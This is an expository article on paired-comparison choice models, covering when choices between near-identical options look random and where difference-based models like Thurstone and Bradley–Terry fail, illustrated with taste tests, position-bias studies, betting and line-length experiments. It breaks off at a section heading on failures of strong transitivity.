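# Are choices between near-identical options random, and where can linear preference models be trusted?

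## What does it mean for a choice between two similar options to be random?

A paired comparison is a choice between two options, such as which of two drinks tastes better, which of two universities to attend, or which of two answers is more useful. Psychologists, economists and statisticians have collected such choices for about a century, partly because people find it easier to compare two things than to rank a long list. They fit models to these choices to give each option a score. Most of these models assume that choices become less predictable as the two options get closer, until a choice between almost equal options is practically a coin flip. If that is right, choices between very similar options contain little information about what people value. But "close" can mean similar in attributes, similar in value, or hard for a person to tell apart, and a 50% choice rate can arise without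 anyone choosing at random.

In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce imagined a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. A row of 401 cups runs from one cube to five, each cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The person has no preference between any cup and its neighbour, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

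Suppose this person now tastes two neighbouring cups 100 times, unlabelled, and chooses the less sweet one 50 times. We could conclude little from this result. A hundred trials leave a margin of about ten percentage points either way, so the true rate could be 45% or 58%. Even a true rate of 50% would fit either a person who tastes no difference and picks blindly (provided that they have no habit of taking the cup on the left) or a person who tastes the difference and does not care about it. It also would not show whether the person likes both cups or finds both undrinkable. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a review of the statistical methods, Cattelan (2012) notes that two people can give identical comparisons while one likes everything on offer and the other dislikes all of it. And if the 100 tastings came from 100 different people, half of them might prefer the sweeter cup and the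 other half the less sweet one.

### Wavering people and divided populations

The choice probability of x over y is how often x is chosen when the same pair is offered repeatedly, either to many people or to one person. Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Stochastic Choice*, describe both interpretations. In the first, the probability is the share of a population that picks x, and each member may have perfectly stable preferences. In the second, a single individual randomizes, and the probability describes that person's choices over time.

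An even split between two options can come from random choice or from fixed differences in taste. If 100 people each pick x or y at random with equal probability, a single round of choices will split about 50 to 50. So will a round in a group where 50 people always pick x and 50 always pick y. But no choice in the second group is random, and anyone who knew a person's taste could predict their choice with certainty.

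Asking everyone to choose a second time distinguishes the two groups. Among the waverers, about 25 people pick x twice, 25 pick y twice, and 50 switch. In the divided group, nobody switches. Real groups mostly fall in between. For example, if half the people pick x 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time, the overall rate is still 50%, but about 18 people in 100 switch (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). When the overall rate is 50%, the expected share of switchers is ½ − 2V, where V is the variance of the individual choice probabilities across people. This formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it to be consistent will look more decided than they are.

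Market researchers meet this problem in taste tests. The trade magazine Quirk's warns that a nearly even split may come from groups of customers with different tastes or from people who cannot tell the products apart. It recommends giving each respondent the same unbranded pair a second time.

The same person does sometimes answer differently when asked the same question again. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked subjects the same questions several times, sometimes far apart and sometimes in a row with a warning that the questions would repeat. A large majority gave differing answers in both cases. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) studied when people waver. In their first experiment, they estimated each participant's utility function from 20 pairs of lotteries and used it to predict inconsistency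 on 37 other pairs, so that they did not use the same choices both to estimate how close someone was to indifference and to test the effect of that closeness. People were less consistent the nearer they were to indifference.

That is good evidence that people choose more randomly when two options have similar estimated utility, meaning the options are about equally good to the person choosing. Two such lotteries can still have quite different prizes and odds. The experiment doesn't show what people do when two options merely look alike.

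Data from groups are harder to interpret. Cattelan uses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared pairs of six universities as places for a semester abroad. Milan and St. Gallen came out almost even, with 135 students choosing Milan, 140 choosing St. Gallen and 28 having no preference. The two are hardly near-identical, since Milan's is an Italian university strong in economics and St. Gallen's is a Swiss one strong in finance. Each student judged the pair only once, so we can't tell directly from the counts whether individuals wavered. But about as many students (26) had no preference between London and Paris, where London won by 186 to 91. This hints that the even vote did not come from widespread personal indifference, since one might then have expected more students to report no preference between Milan and St. Gallen.

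### Alike in attributes, alike in value, hard to tell apart

Near-copies are options with almost the same attributes. A near tie is a pair of options that the chooser values almost equally, however different their attributes. Two options are hard to tell apart when the difference between them is below the chooser's discrimination threshold, the smallest difference that a person detects at a stated rate, commonly 75% of the time. Neighbouring cups in Luce's row fit all three descriptions, which is probably why the coin-flip claim looks so obvious when people think of such examples.

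Two options can have nearly identical attributes but very different values. Suppose two door keys are cut from the same blank and differ by half a millimetre in one notch. They are near-copies on any ordinary list of attributes (metal, weight, length, shape), but only one opens the door, so that key is much more valuable to someone locked out. Someone who has tried both and marked the right one will choose it practically every time. Someone who has to go by eye will pick it about half the time. The gap in value is just as large for them, so the 50% reflects ignorance rather than indifference.

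A concert ticket and a day's skiing are easy to tell apart and have almost no attributes in common. A person may still value them equally and sometimes choose one, sometimes the other.

| Pair | Attributes | Value to the chooser | Can the chooser tell them apart? | Plausible choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring cups of coffee | Almost the same | Almost equal | No | Near 50% |
| Two keys, judged by eye | Almost the same | Very different | No | Near 50% |
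| The same keys, tried and marked | Almost the same | Very different | Yes | Near 100% for the right key |
| Concert or skiing, equally liked | Very different | Equal | Yes | Near 50% |

"Telling apart" refers here to the options themselves. A person can easily tell a concert from a day's skiing and still struggle to say which they would enjoy more. Luce had this difficulty in discriminating value in mind when he objected to theories in which people always know which of two options has the higher utility.

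### From scores to choice probabilities

The standard models start from scores and bring in attributes later. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that a person comparing the same two specimens of handwriting on different occasions does not always give the same answer. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a typical value, and he defined his psychological scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. In each comparison, the person picks the specimen that makes the stronger impression at that moment.

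The difference between two fluctuating impressions has a standard deviation of √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂), where σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much each impression fluctuates and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, both options fluctuate equally and independently. The standard deviation of the difference is then √2 times that of a single impression. With scores s measured in units of that single standard deviation, the formula is

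P(x over y) = Φ((s_x − s_y) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Thurstone knew that independence was a simplification: an observer in a generous mood may overrate both specimens at once, which makes r positive.

The Bradley–Terry model reaches a similar curve by another route. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give its usual forms. Each option has a positive strength γ, and an option's chance of winning is its share of the pair's total strength, γ_x / (γ_x + γ_y). With the score s defined as the logarithm of γ, this becomes

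P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_x − s_y))

so the score difference is the logarithm of the odds that x wins. A difference of 3, for instance, means odds of about 20 to 1.

| Score difference | Thurstone, Case V | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.8% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 95.3% |

The two scales use different units, so the columns are not closely comparable. In both columns, a difference of about 1 gives a choice rate of roughly 75%, the usual threshold for a just noticeable difference. Some authors also absorb the √2 into the scale, so in Cattelan's version of Thurstone's model a difference of 1 gives 84%.

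These formulas can describe Luce's coffee drinker. Suppose that the scores are evenly spaced along the row and that the first cup beats the last 98% of the time, a Bradley–Terry difference of 4. Neighbouring cups then differ by 0.01, and the better one wins 50.25% of the time. A strong preference between the first and last cups is therefore consistent with nearly random choices between neighbours. In Luce's own account, the semiorder, the drinker prefers x to y only if x's score is higher by more than a fixed threshold, and otherwise has no preference between them. No practicable taste test on neighbouring cups alone could decide between the two accounts, because even after 160,000 tastings of one pair, the standard error of the observed rate would be half as large as the deviation from 50%.

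Thurstone stated his law for a single observer who judges each pair many times. He then extended it to groups in which each person judges each pair once, on the condition that the group is not "split in some curious way". In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he applied Case V this way, using the share of a population in place of one person's probability. This substitution can be badly misleading when the population is split. Suppose half of a population has a Bradley–Terry difference of +3 between two options and the other half has a difference of −3. Each option is chosen 50% of the time overall, so a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices scores them equally, although each person chooses the same way about 95% of the time. Fang and colleagues describe mixture models for such populations, which give each hidden group its own scores, and call them "notoriously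 difficult to analyze".

### Two meanings of "linear"

Both formulas have the shape P(x over y) = F(s_x − s_y), in which only the difference between the scores matters. Cattelan points out that the statistician H. A. David called all models of this shape linear. The word has a second use, in which an option's score is a weighted sum of its measured attributes:

s_x = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_k x_k

A model can have one property without the other. The plain Bradley–Terry model gives each option its own score without using attributes. The reward models that developers use to train language models on human preferences, which Fang and colleagues also cover, typically keep the score difference but use a neural network to compute the scores. Conversely, a model could compute each score as a weighted sum of attributes but let the amount of noise vary from pair to pair, so that the score difference alone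 would not determine the probability. To avoid confusion, we can call a model difference-based if the score difference alone determines the probability, linear-in-features if its scores are weighted sums of attributes, and a linear pairwise model only if both are true.

A weighted sum can help explain why a vote is nearly even. Cattelan fits a version of Thurstone's model to the Vienna survey, with weights for a university's specialism and location and for the student's languages. Relative to St. Gallen, Milan gains 0.757 for its strength in economics and loses 0.835 for being in a Latin country, which leaves it at −0.078, a near tie. For students with a good knowledge of Italian, Milan gains a further 1.004. The fitted weights imply that such a student prefers Milan with a probability of 78% and St. Gallen with 14%, while for a student without Italian the figures are 41% and 47%. The almost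 even vote therefore came partly from combining a group that strongly preferred Milan with a larger group that had little preference, a mild form of the split that Thurstone had warned about.

### Where the 50% comes from

In a difference-based model without ties, x loses whenever y wins, so F(−d) = 1 − F(d) for any score difference d. At d = 0 this forces F(0) = ½. If F is also smooth, a small difference cannot move the probability far:

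P(x over y) ≈ ½ + F′(0) × d

The slope F′(0) is about 0.28 in Thurstone's Case V and 0.25 in Bradley–Terry, which gives the table's 52.8% and 52.5% for a difference of 0.1. Other smooth curves have different slopes but behave the same way near zero. The curves are smooth because choices are noisy. For a chooser without noise, who always takes the higher-scoring option however small the difference, F jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Whether a difference is small therefore depends on the amount of noise. For a person with a tenth of the usual noise, a Bradley–Terry difference of 0.1 has the same effect as a difference of 1 normally would, and the choice rate rises from 52.5% to 73.1%.

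This derivation shows that options of nearly equal value are chosen nearly equally often, but it does not involve their attributes. It also assumes that a single scale works for every pair of options, which is known to fail in some cases. To conclude that choices between nearly identical options are close to random, we must also assume that a small change in attributes causes only a small change in score. A linear-in-features model satisfies this assumption because its score difference is the weighted sum of the attribute differences, which shrinks to zero as the attributes converge.

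The premise is reasonable for coffee and sugar but false for the keys. A key has no value if a notch is too shallow or too deep for the lock, so its value jumps at the right depth instead of rising gradually. Unless a weighted sum gave notch depth an enormous weight, it would score the two keys almost the same and predict a choice rate close to 50%, even though a person who has tried both would choose the working key without hesitation. The concert and the day's skiing do not cause this problem. Their attributes differ a great deal, but gains on some can offset losses on others, and the model then predicts 50% because the two options are equal in value, even though they are not similar.

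## What do people do when they can barely tell the options apart?

A difference-based model predicts that people will choose between almost equal options about equally often. One way to test this is to use identical options. Sensory scientists, who run taste tests for food companies, sometimes give people two samples of the same product and ask which they prefer. They call the two samples a placebo pair, and they usually allow the answer "no preference", which seems to be the only sensible one.

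### Preferences between identical potato chips

In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003) gave over 2,000 American and Korean consumers placebo pairs, which are pairs of identical samples. After a preliminary experiment they used potato chips, and people marked their answers on a sheet with a single "no preference" option. Only about 30% chose that option, whether it was listed first, second or third. The other 70% or so reported a preference between identical chips.

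Some people who stated a preference may have noticed a real difference, since the samples were only "putatively identical" and two chips from one bag can differ in salt or crispness. But the answers also depended heavily on the options offered. When the answer sheet had two or three "no preference" options instead of one, up to about 60% of people chose one of them. Someone ticking boxes at random would choose "no preference" 33% of the time if it had one box out of three, and 60% of the time if it had three out of five. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since Korean consumers chose the single option less often than Americans did, and random ticking would not differ between countries. Even so, adding options to the form is unlikely to have made people more indifferent to the chips.

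Inferring people's preferences from their ratings of how much they liked each sample also produced more "no preference" results. This is unsurprising, because a person who gives both samples the same rating may still like one slightly more.

The researchers wanted these figures as a baseline. If a company compares an old recipe with a new one and 30% of people have no preference, it can conclude little until it knows how many would report no preference between two samples of the old recipe. Sensory scientists have proposed calling the share of people who report a preference between identical samples of a given kind of product the "identicality norm". Suppose the norm for chips is 70%, split evenly between the two samples, and a test of two recipes finds that 45% prefer the old one, 45% prefer the new one and 10% have no preference. The recipes tie, but if they were identical, about 30% of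 people would be expected to have no preference. The result suggests that some people like the old recipe better and others the new one, and the company can detect this split without asking anyone twice.

The norm has to come from a large sample, because the usual significance test treats it as exact. If the norm and the new results each come from 100 people, and the true rate of "no preference" is the same in both, a significance test at the 5% level will show a difference about 17% of the time. The norm also varies with the product and, as Jeon and colleagues found, with the country and the wording of the form.

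People report preferences even in placebo pairs, where the samples are identical, but a single answer doesn't show whether they would give the same one again. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (2015), Lam, King and colleagues had consumers compare slightly different products in three test formats. The products were fruit drinks with 7% and 8% sugar, and ordinary and lightly salted chips. In the first format, people judged one pair of different samples and one placebo pair. In the second, they tasted three samples, two of them the same, and in the third, they tasted four, two of each product. The formats with three and four samples contained a hidden repetition, and anyone who reported no preference in them then had to try to tell the samples apart.

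In every format Lam and colleagues tested, fewer than 30% of the 90 people chose "no preference". Some of those who chose it could tell the samples apart and others could not. Individual answers were unstable. Even people who were consistent within the three-sample or four-sample format contradicted themselves when the format changed, though the change itself may have caused some of these contradictions.

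The group as a whole was more consistent, with the sweeter drink and the saltier chips coming out ahead in all three formats. However, the preliminary analysis found a statistically significant lead only for the drinks in the paired test and for the chips in the three-sample test. Individual answers were noisy but probably not purely random. A small real preference can show up in the group total even when hardly anyone expresses it reliably.

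### Identical stockings and the pull of position

People who can't base a choice on the products may base it on something else, such as position. In a mock consumer survey described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. The researchers found this effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people's judgments of clothing through its smell.

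No one mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Researchers still dispute what this proves about self-knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people's ignorance of what caused a decision does not discredit their reports of the decision process. Position affected the choices whichever side of that dispute is right.

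In *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani report that four identical pairs of stockings received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, from left to right. With 52 people, that is 6, 9, 16 and 21 choices. If everyone had picked at random with equal chances, a result this uneven would occur only about once or twice in a hundred such surveys. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these choices, treating each position as a different product, would give the right-most stockings a 78% chance of beating the left-most ones, a score difference of 1.25, even though they did not differ in quality.

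People do not always favour the option on the right. *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues, 2006) reports a series of experiments that found this bias in only one specific spatial arrangement. In an earlier American supermarket study discussed by Nakajima and colleagues, 52% of the items shoppers took came from the middle of three rows of identical products. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a much weaker preference for the middle, with people choosing the middle item of five about 23% of the time rather than the 20% expected by chance. They also favoured the middle pair of five identical pairs of white socks pinned up in a column. The review *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays* describes similar differences between other settings. For example, candidates benefit from being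 listed first on a ballot, while people taking multiple-choice tests tend to prefer the middle answers.

Nakajima and colleagues repeated the supermarket study in three Japanese stores and found a bias to the right. Where two rows held the same product, shoppers had taken 738 items from the right-hand row and 620 from the left, or 54% against 46%. In a university cafeteria, where diners took disposable chopsticks from three adjacent bins, the right-hand bin lost about 129 pairs between fillings, the middle one 86 and the left one 66. (The researchers had 13 students estimate these numbers from photographs, because many of the chopsticks were hidden.)

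They suspect that the explanation is which hand people use. In an earlier experiment by Nakajima and two other colleagues, participants picked items from shelves that each held four identical objects. The experimenters put a blood-pressure cuff on one of each participant's arms, supposedly to monitor their reactions, so that participants would reach with the other hand. Those who used their right hand took the right-most object 62% of the time, and those who used their left hand took the left-most one 63% of the time. Their choices were far from random, even though the objects were identical, because the side they favored depended on the hand they used.

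A 50% choice rate does not prove that people are choosing at random. If someone always picks the item on the right, and each product is on the right half the time, each product gets half of that person's choices, even though anyone who knew the positions could have predicted every one. Repeating the question can also mislead. If the products stay in place, this person picks the same one again and seems to have a firm preference between identical things. If the products swap places, this person switches every time, whereas someone choosing at random would switch only half the time. To test whether choices between similar options are random, researchers therefore have to vary the positions and record them.

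### Bets that people accept half the time

Identical samples show only how people choose when the options don't differ. To see how choices change as the difference grows, researchers need options whose value they can adjust in small steps. Small amounts of money are convenient for this.

The statistician Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, did this in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951). Moscati notes in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* that the economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis had criticized Thurstone for using imaginary goods in an earlier study of preferences. That criticism influenced Mosteller and Nogee's design, and their participants played for real money.

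The participants were ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard. Between February and May 1949, they repeatedly decided whether to accept bets on a dice version of poker. The experimenters showed a hand of five numbers, such as 66431, which counts as a pair of sixes. A participant who accepted the bet rolled five dice, won a stated prize if they beat the hand, and lost five cents if they did not. Those who refused neither won nor lost anything. The prizes ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07, and everyone knew the odds.

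The acceptance rate for bets on a given hand rose gradually with the prize, along an S-shaped curve. Participants hardly ever accepted when the prize was small and nearly always did when it was large. In between, the same person accepted the same bet on some occasions and refused it on others. If people had fixed preferences and no noise, each participant would have refused every bet on that hand up to some prize and accepted every bet above it. The models of Thurstone and of Bradley and Terry predict the S-shape, which appeared here in individuals who faced the same choice many times.

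Mosteller and Nogee used the middle of the curve to measure utility. They treated each participant as indifferent at the prize where that person accepted the bet half the time. Let p be the chance of winning, and let refusing have a utility of 0 and losing five cents a utility of −1. If the participant maximizes expected utility, indifference means that p × u(prize) − (1 − p) = 0, so u(prize) = (1 − p)/p. With a one-in-three chance of winning, the prize at which a participant accepts half the time has a utility of 2. The experimenters repeated this with different hands to get seven points on each person's utility curve.

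This is strong evidence that choices become less predictable as two options approach each other in value. It can't show that a 50% choice rate means indifference, because the experimenters defined indifference that way. It also isn't evidence about options that look alike, because the bets near the middle of the curve, like the lottery pairs of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, were close in value but not nearly identical.

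### Choosing the longer line

When people choose between bets, the experimenter has to infer how much each bet is worth to them from their choices. The economist John Smith and the psychologist Sean Duffy avoided this by paying people to choose the longer of two lines. The longer line always earned more, so the experimenters knew which choice was right.

In *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, Duffy and Smith (2023) collected 14,280 choices from 119 people. Each person judged 60 pairs of lines twice, once at a high rate of pay and once at half that rate. They could see only one line at a time but could click back and forth for as long as they liked. The lines in each pair differed in length by between 1 pixel, about half a millimetre on the screen, and 40 pixels.

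For *The random thickness of indifference*, Duffy and Smith (2024) ran a similar experiment with 113 people and 12 pairs of lines. Each person judged every pair ten times. Five times they had to choose a line, and the other five times they could also say they were indifferent, in which case the computer flipped a coin for them. The table shows results for pairs in which the longer line measured 240 pixels, or about 11 centimetres.

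| Difference in length | Chose the longer line, 2023 | Chose the longer line when forced to choose, 2024 | Said they were indifferent when allowed to, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 50.8% | 49.7% | 18.6% |
| 5 pixels | 69.3% | 69.2% | 14.9% |
| 15 pixels | 91.6% | 91.0% | 9.0% |
| 20 pixels | 95.0% | 96.5% | 6.0% |
| 30 pixels | 99.2% | 98.6% | 2.1% |

The two experiments gave very similar results. Accuracy rose smoothly from chance to near certainty as the difference in length grew, which is probably the clearest support for the coin-flip claim. When the lines differed by 1 pixel, people chose the longer one in 402 of 803 forced choices across the two experiments, or 50.1% of the time.

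We can't be sure that people were merely guessing even when the lines differed by only 1 pixel. If the curve stays smooth, the results for larger differences suggest that people would choose the longer line roughly 54% of the time at 1 pixel. The share in the forced choices was slightly lower, as it would be if people could not detect so small a difference at all, but the margin of error on 803 choices is about 3.5 percentage points either way. In the trials where people could declare indifference, those who picked a line chose the longer one 56% of the time (259 of 460). There is too little data to tell whether people had a very weak ability to see the difference or none.

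People were also reluctant to say that they were indifferent, much like the consumers with their potato chips. When the lines differed by 1 pixel, people declared indifference in only 105 of 565 trials, although they were no better than chance when forced to choose. They knew that one line was always longer, which may have discouraged them. They were also inconsistent. In 518 cases, a person declared indifference at least once in the five trials with a given pair, but they did so all five times in only three of those cases. Duffy and Smith point out that their design could miss some indifference, since people may have picked a line at random instead of declaring it. The design could also exaggerate indifference, if people trusted the computer's random choice more than their own eyes.

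#### Which difference matters?

In the 2023 experiment, a 10-pixel difference was worth the same amount of money whether the lines were short or long, but it was harder to see when they were long. As a result, people chose the longer line 89.5% of the time when the lines measured 160 and 150 pixels, but only 78.2% of the time when they measured 320 and 310. A model based on differences in length or pay would have to predict the same rate for both pairs. The models fitted better when Duffy and Smith used the logarithm of length, so that relative differences counted.

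Higher pay did not make people significantly more accurate either, though they clicked between the lines more often and took longer to decide. The errors came from the limits of their eyesight, as with the two door keys, and not from indifference between more money and less.

With that adjustment, difference-based models described the choices well. The S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry model fitted slightly better than Thurstone's in 17 of the 18 versions that Duffy and Smith tried. They also checked 56 sets of three lines for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that people pick the longest line over the shortest at least as often as they pick the longer line in either other pair. It held in 54 sets, and simulated people whose only flaw was random error in judging length typically produced the same number. But the lines differed only in length, so the choices did not require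 weighing one quality against another, which such models have more trouble describing.

#### Habits in the noise

The errors were also biased. In the 2023 experiment, people chose the line on the left slightly more often than the one on the right, and they also favoured lines higher up or nearer the edge of the screen. They tended to stay with the side they had chosen in the previous trial.

Knowing which side a person favoured helped predict these choices much more than knowing how well they judged length. Duffy and Smith compared their models using a standard measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better. A model in which everyone had the same sensitivity to length and the same side bias scored 14,145. Letting sensitivity vary between people lowered this to 13,927, and letting side bias vary lowered it to 13,051. A model that ignores position treats these biases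 as noise. The experimenters randomized the sides, which keeps the biases from favouring the longer or the shorter line on average but doesn't make individual choices random.

#### A millimetre is not always a small difference

The payment rule in these experiments guaranteed that lines of almost the same length were worth almost the same amount, and it tied value to something people find hard to judge by eye. Neither always holds for similar options. The door keys differed greatly in value, and even a small difference in value can be obvious. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) worried about small but obvious differences, because people then choose the same way every time and the choice rate no longer indicates how large the difference in value is. Their example was a choice between five cents and six cents, where people can be expected to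 take the six cents every time.

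## Can near-identical options produce a clear preference?

Nobody chooses at random between five cents and six, although the two amounts are nearly the same. Two well-known arguments against difference-based models use thought experiments about this kind of choice. In both, one option is a copy of another with a small improvement.

*Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, credits the first to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who published it in 1958. A consumer chooses between two bundles, A and B, which contain different amounts of many goods. The choice involves several hard trade-offs, and the consumer picks each bundle half the time. Now someone adds a little extra to A and takes nothing out. The consumer will always choose the improved bundle over the original. But the extra hardly makes the trade-offs with B easier, so the consumer will probably still hesitate between the improved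 bundle and B.

The second example comes from the statistician L. J. Savage. A child in a shop can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The owner brings out another bicycle, identical except for minor improvements such as a bell. The child still can't decide between a bicycle and the pony. When a parent makes the child choose between the two bicycles, the child immediately picks the one with the bell. The psychologist Amos Tversky later retold the story with a trip to Rome, a trip to Paris, and the same trip to Paris with a small cash bonus.

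The choices in these examples are harder for difference-based models to predict than the choice between the two door keys. Such a model could predict that choice once it had the right scores, because the keys' scores were far apart. The bicycles are close in value as well as in attributes. A bell on one of them settles the choice, even though a bell is worth so little that it barely affects the choice between a bicycle and a pony.

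### Why one score per option is not enough

Suppose the child picks the plain bicycle over the pony 50% of the time, and the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 99% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the child to pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony at least as often as the larger of those two rates, so adding the bell would have to raise the bicycle's rate against the pony from 50% to at least 99%.

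The Bradley–Terry model leads to the same conclusion. A 99% choice rate means that the bell adds 4.6 to a bicycle's score. The plain bicycle and the pony have equal scores, so the bicycle with the bell is also 4.6 ahead of the pony and should beat it 99% of the time. We could instead start from the other comparison. If the child picks the bicycle with the bell over the pony 52% of the time, the bell adds only 0.08, and the model predicts that the child will choose almost at random between the two bicycles. No single value for the bell gives both 99% and 52%. (The example uses 99% because Luce's model, which for pairs is the same as Bradley–Terry, excludes cases where one option always wins, as Becker and DeGroot (1974), in *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects*, explain.)

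Changing the shape of the curve does not help. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) shows that strong stochastic transitivity follows whenever each option has one fixed score and its chance of winning rises with its own score and falls with its rival's. If the plain bicycle and the pony have the same score, any third option has the same chance of beating either one. This applies to Thurstone's Case V and every other model that uses an increasing curve to turn score differences into choice probabilities.

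Moderate stochastic transitivity is easier to satisfy because it uses the smaller of the two rates. It requires only that people choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony at least 50% of the time.

In a group of people, the same pattern can appear even if nobody hesitates. Suppose 100 children all like bells, but 50 prefer any bicycle to any pony and the other 50 prefer any pony to any bicycle. All 100 will pick a bicycle with a bell over a plain one, and exactly 50 will pick it over a pony. *Random Choice and Differentiation* (He and Natenzon, 2023) gives a similar example about elections. Two equally good candidates with very different platforms split the vote evenly. A weaker third candidate has nearly the same platform as the first. The first candidate beats the third easily, because their policies are similar and the first is plainly the better candidate. The second candidate beats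 the third only narrowly, because many voters prefer the third candidate's policies and will accept a weaker candidate to get them.

### Rectangles of the same and different shapes

The choice rates in the thought experiments are assumptions, but Tversky and Edward Russo measured some in 1969. They showed inmates of a Michigan prison pairs of rectangles on a screen and rewarded them for picking the one with the larger area. As with Duffy and Smith's lines, there was a correct answer whenever the areas differed. The rectangles came in five areas and two shapes, with a height either five times or one and a half times the width.

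He and Natenzon pick out three of these rectangles. Two have the same area but different shapes. The third is slightly larger than both and similar in shape to one of them. Participants correctly chose the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other rectangle had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when the shapes differed, even though the difference in area was the same.

A Bradley–Terry model could fit these two figures only by giving the two smaller rectangles different scores. The one with the different shape would have to beat the other 74% of the time, even though their areas are equal. Tversky and Russo compared medium-sized rectangles of both shapes with larger and smaller ones of both shapes. If comparisons within a shape are easier in both cases, a consistent illusion about the size of tall, thin rectangles can't explain the results, because they would have to look bigger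 in one case and smaller in the other. In He and Natenzon's analysis, a model that treats the two shapes alike fit the 3,744 choices well.

There also seem to be enough data to rule out chance. The 3,744 choices cover 16 pairs, or 234 per pair if evenly divided. At that sample size, the gap between 85% and 67% is more than four standard errors, although this somewhat overstates the certainty because the same people made repeated choices.

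In the fitted model, a given difference in area affects choices less when the shapes differ. The table gives choice rates calculated from He and Natenzon's estimates.

| Difference in area | Chose the larger, same shape | Chose the larger, different shapes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 59% | 52% |
| 5% | 83% | 59% |
| 10% | 91% | 67% |

People needed roughly five times the difference in area to judge different shapes as accurately as similar ones. For similar shapes, the fitted curve reaches 67% accuracy when the areas differ by about 2%. The observed rates for individual pairs vary somewhat around the fitted curves.

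The experiment tested perception, not preference. But comparing rectangles of different shapes is like the child's choice between a bicycle and a pony because both involve a trade-off. People have to weigh a gain in height against a loss in width, whereas the larger of two rectangles with the same shape is both taller and wider.

### Lotteries with a better neighbour

Choices between lotteries come closer to Savage's example, because people have to decide what they want. In *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012) studied 22 male students at Caltech and excluded one whose choices were erratic. Each student first chose repeatedly between a safer lottery, with a 70% chance of $20, and a riskier one, with a 30% chance of a prize between $30 and $80. From these choices, the researchers estimated the riskier lottery's prize at which that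 student would find the two lotteries equally good.

The experimenters then added a third lottery, called a decoy. The student looked at all three for eight seconds, one disappeared, and he had two seconds to choose between the remaining two. At the end, the experimenters picked one trial at random and played the lottery the student had chosen for real money.

Some decoys offered both a higher chance of winning and a larger prize than the safer lottery, as an 80% chance of $24 would. He and Natenzon report that students chose one such decoy over the safer lottery 95% of the time, but over the riskier lottery only 78% of the time. If the safer and riskier lotteries were equally good, a model with one score per option would have to predict the same rate for both comparisons. Another decoy offered a lower chance of winning and a smaller prize than the safer lottery. Students chose the safer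 lottery over this decoy 96% of the time, but chose the riskier lottery over it only 67% of the time.

Soltani and colleagues found that most students chose one of the two lotteries, safer or riskier, more often than the other in the second task, so the two were not exactly equal in practice. This difference can't explain both results. A Bradley–Terry model fits the figures for the better decoy only if the riskier lottery beats the safer one 84% of the time, but fits those for the worse decoy only if the safer lottery wins 92% of the time.

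A more serious problem is that the students had always seen a third lottery just before choosing. The experiment's main finding was that these decoys change how people choose between the other two options. A decoy that was better than one lottery made people less likely to choose that lottery, and a decoy that was worse than it generally made them more likely to. Both effects would exaggerate the advantage people see in one near neighbour over the other. Soltani and colleagues included trials with a choice between a decoy and another lottery only to stop students from guessing which option would disappear, and they left those trials out of their own analysis. The 95% and 78% therefore don't come from a clean comparison of pairs, and some of the gap may come from the third option.

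An older experiment had no third option. In 1985, the psychologist Jerome Busemeyer had people choose between a gamble and a sure amount of money, and paid them according to the results. Rieskamp and colleagues describe two of the gambles, which both paid nothing on average but had standard deviations of 5 cents and 50 cents.

| Sure amount | Chose the 5-cent gamble | Chose the 50-cent gamble |
|---|---|---|
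| Lose 1 cent | 75% | 56% |
| Gain 1 cent | 30% | 50% |

Replacing a certain loss of one cent with a certain gain of one cent lowered the choice rate by 45 percentage points for the 5-cent gamble and by only 6 points for the 50-cent gamble. This two-cent change mattered much more for the 5-cent gamble because that gamble usually paid out a few cents either way, which made it fairly similar to a sure amount. Giving each option a single score can't explain this either, because the first row implies that the 5-cent gamble has the higher score and the second row implies that the 50-cent gamble does.

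### How often strong transitivity fails

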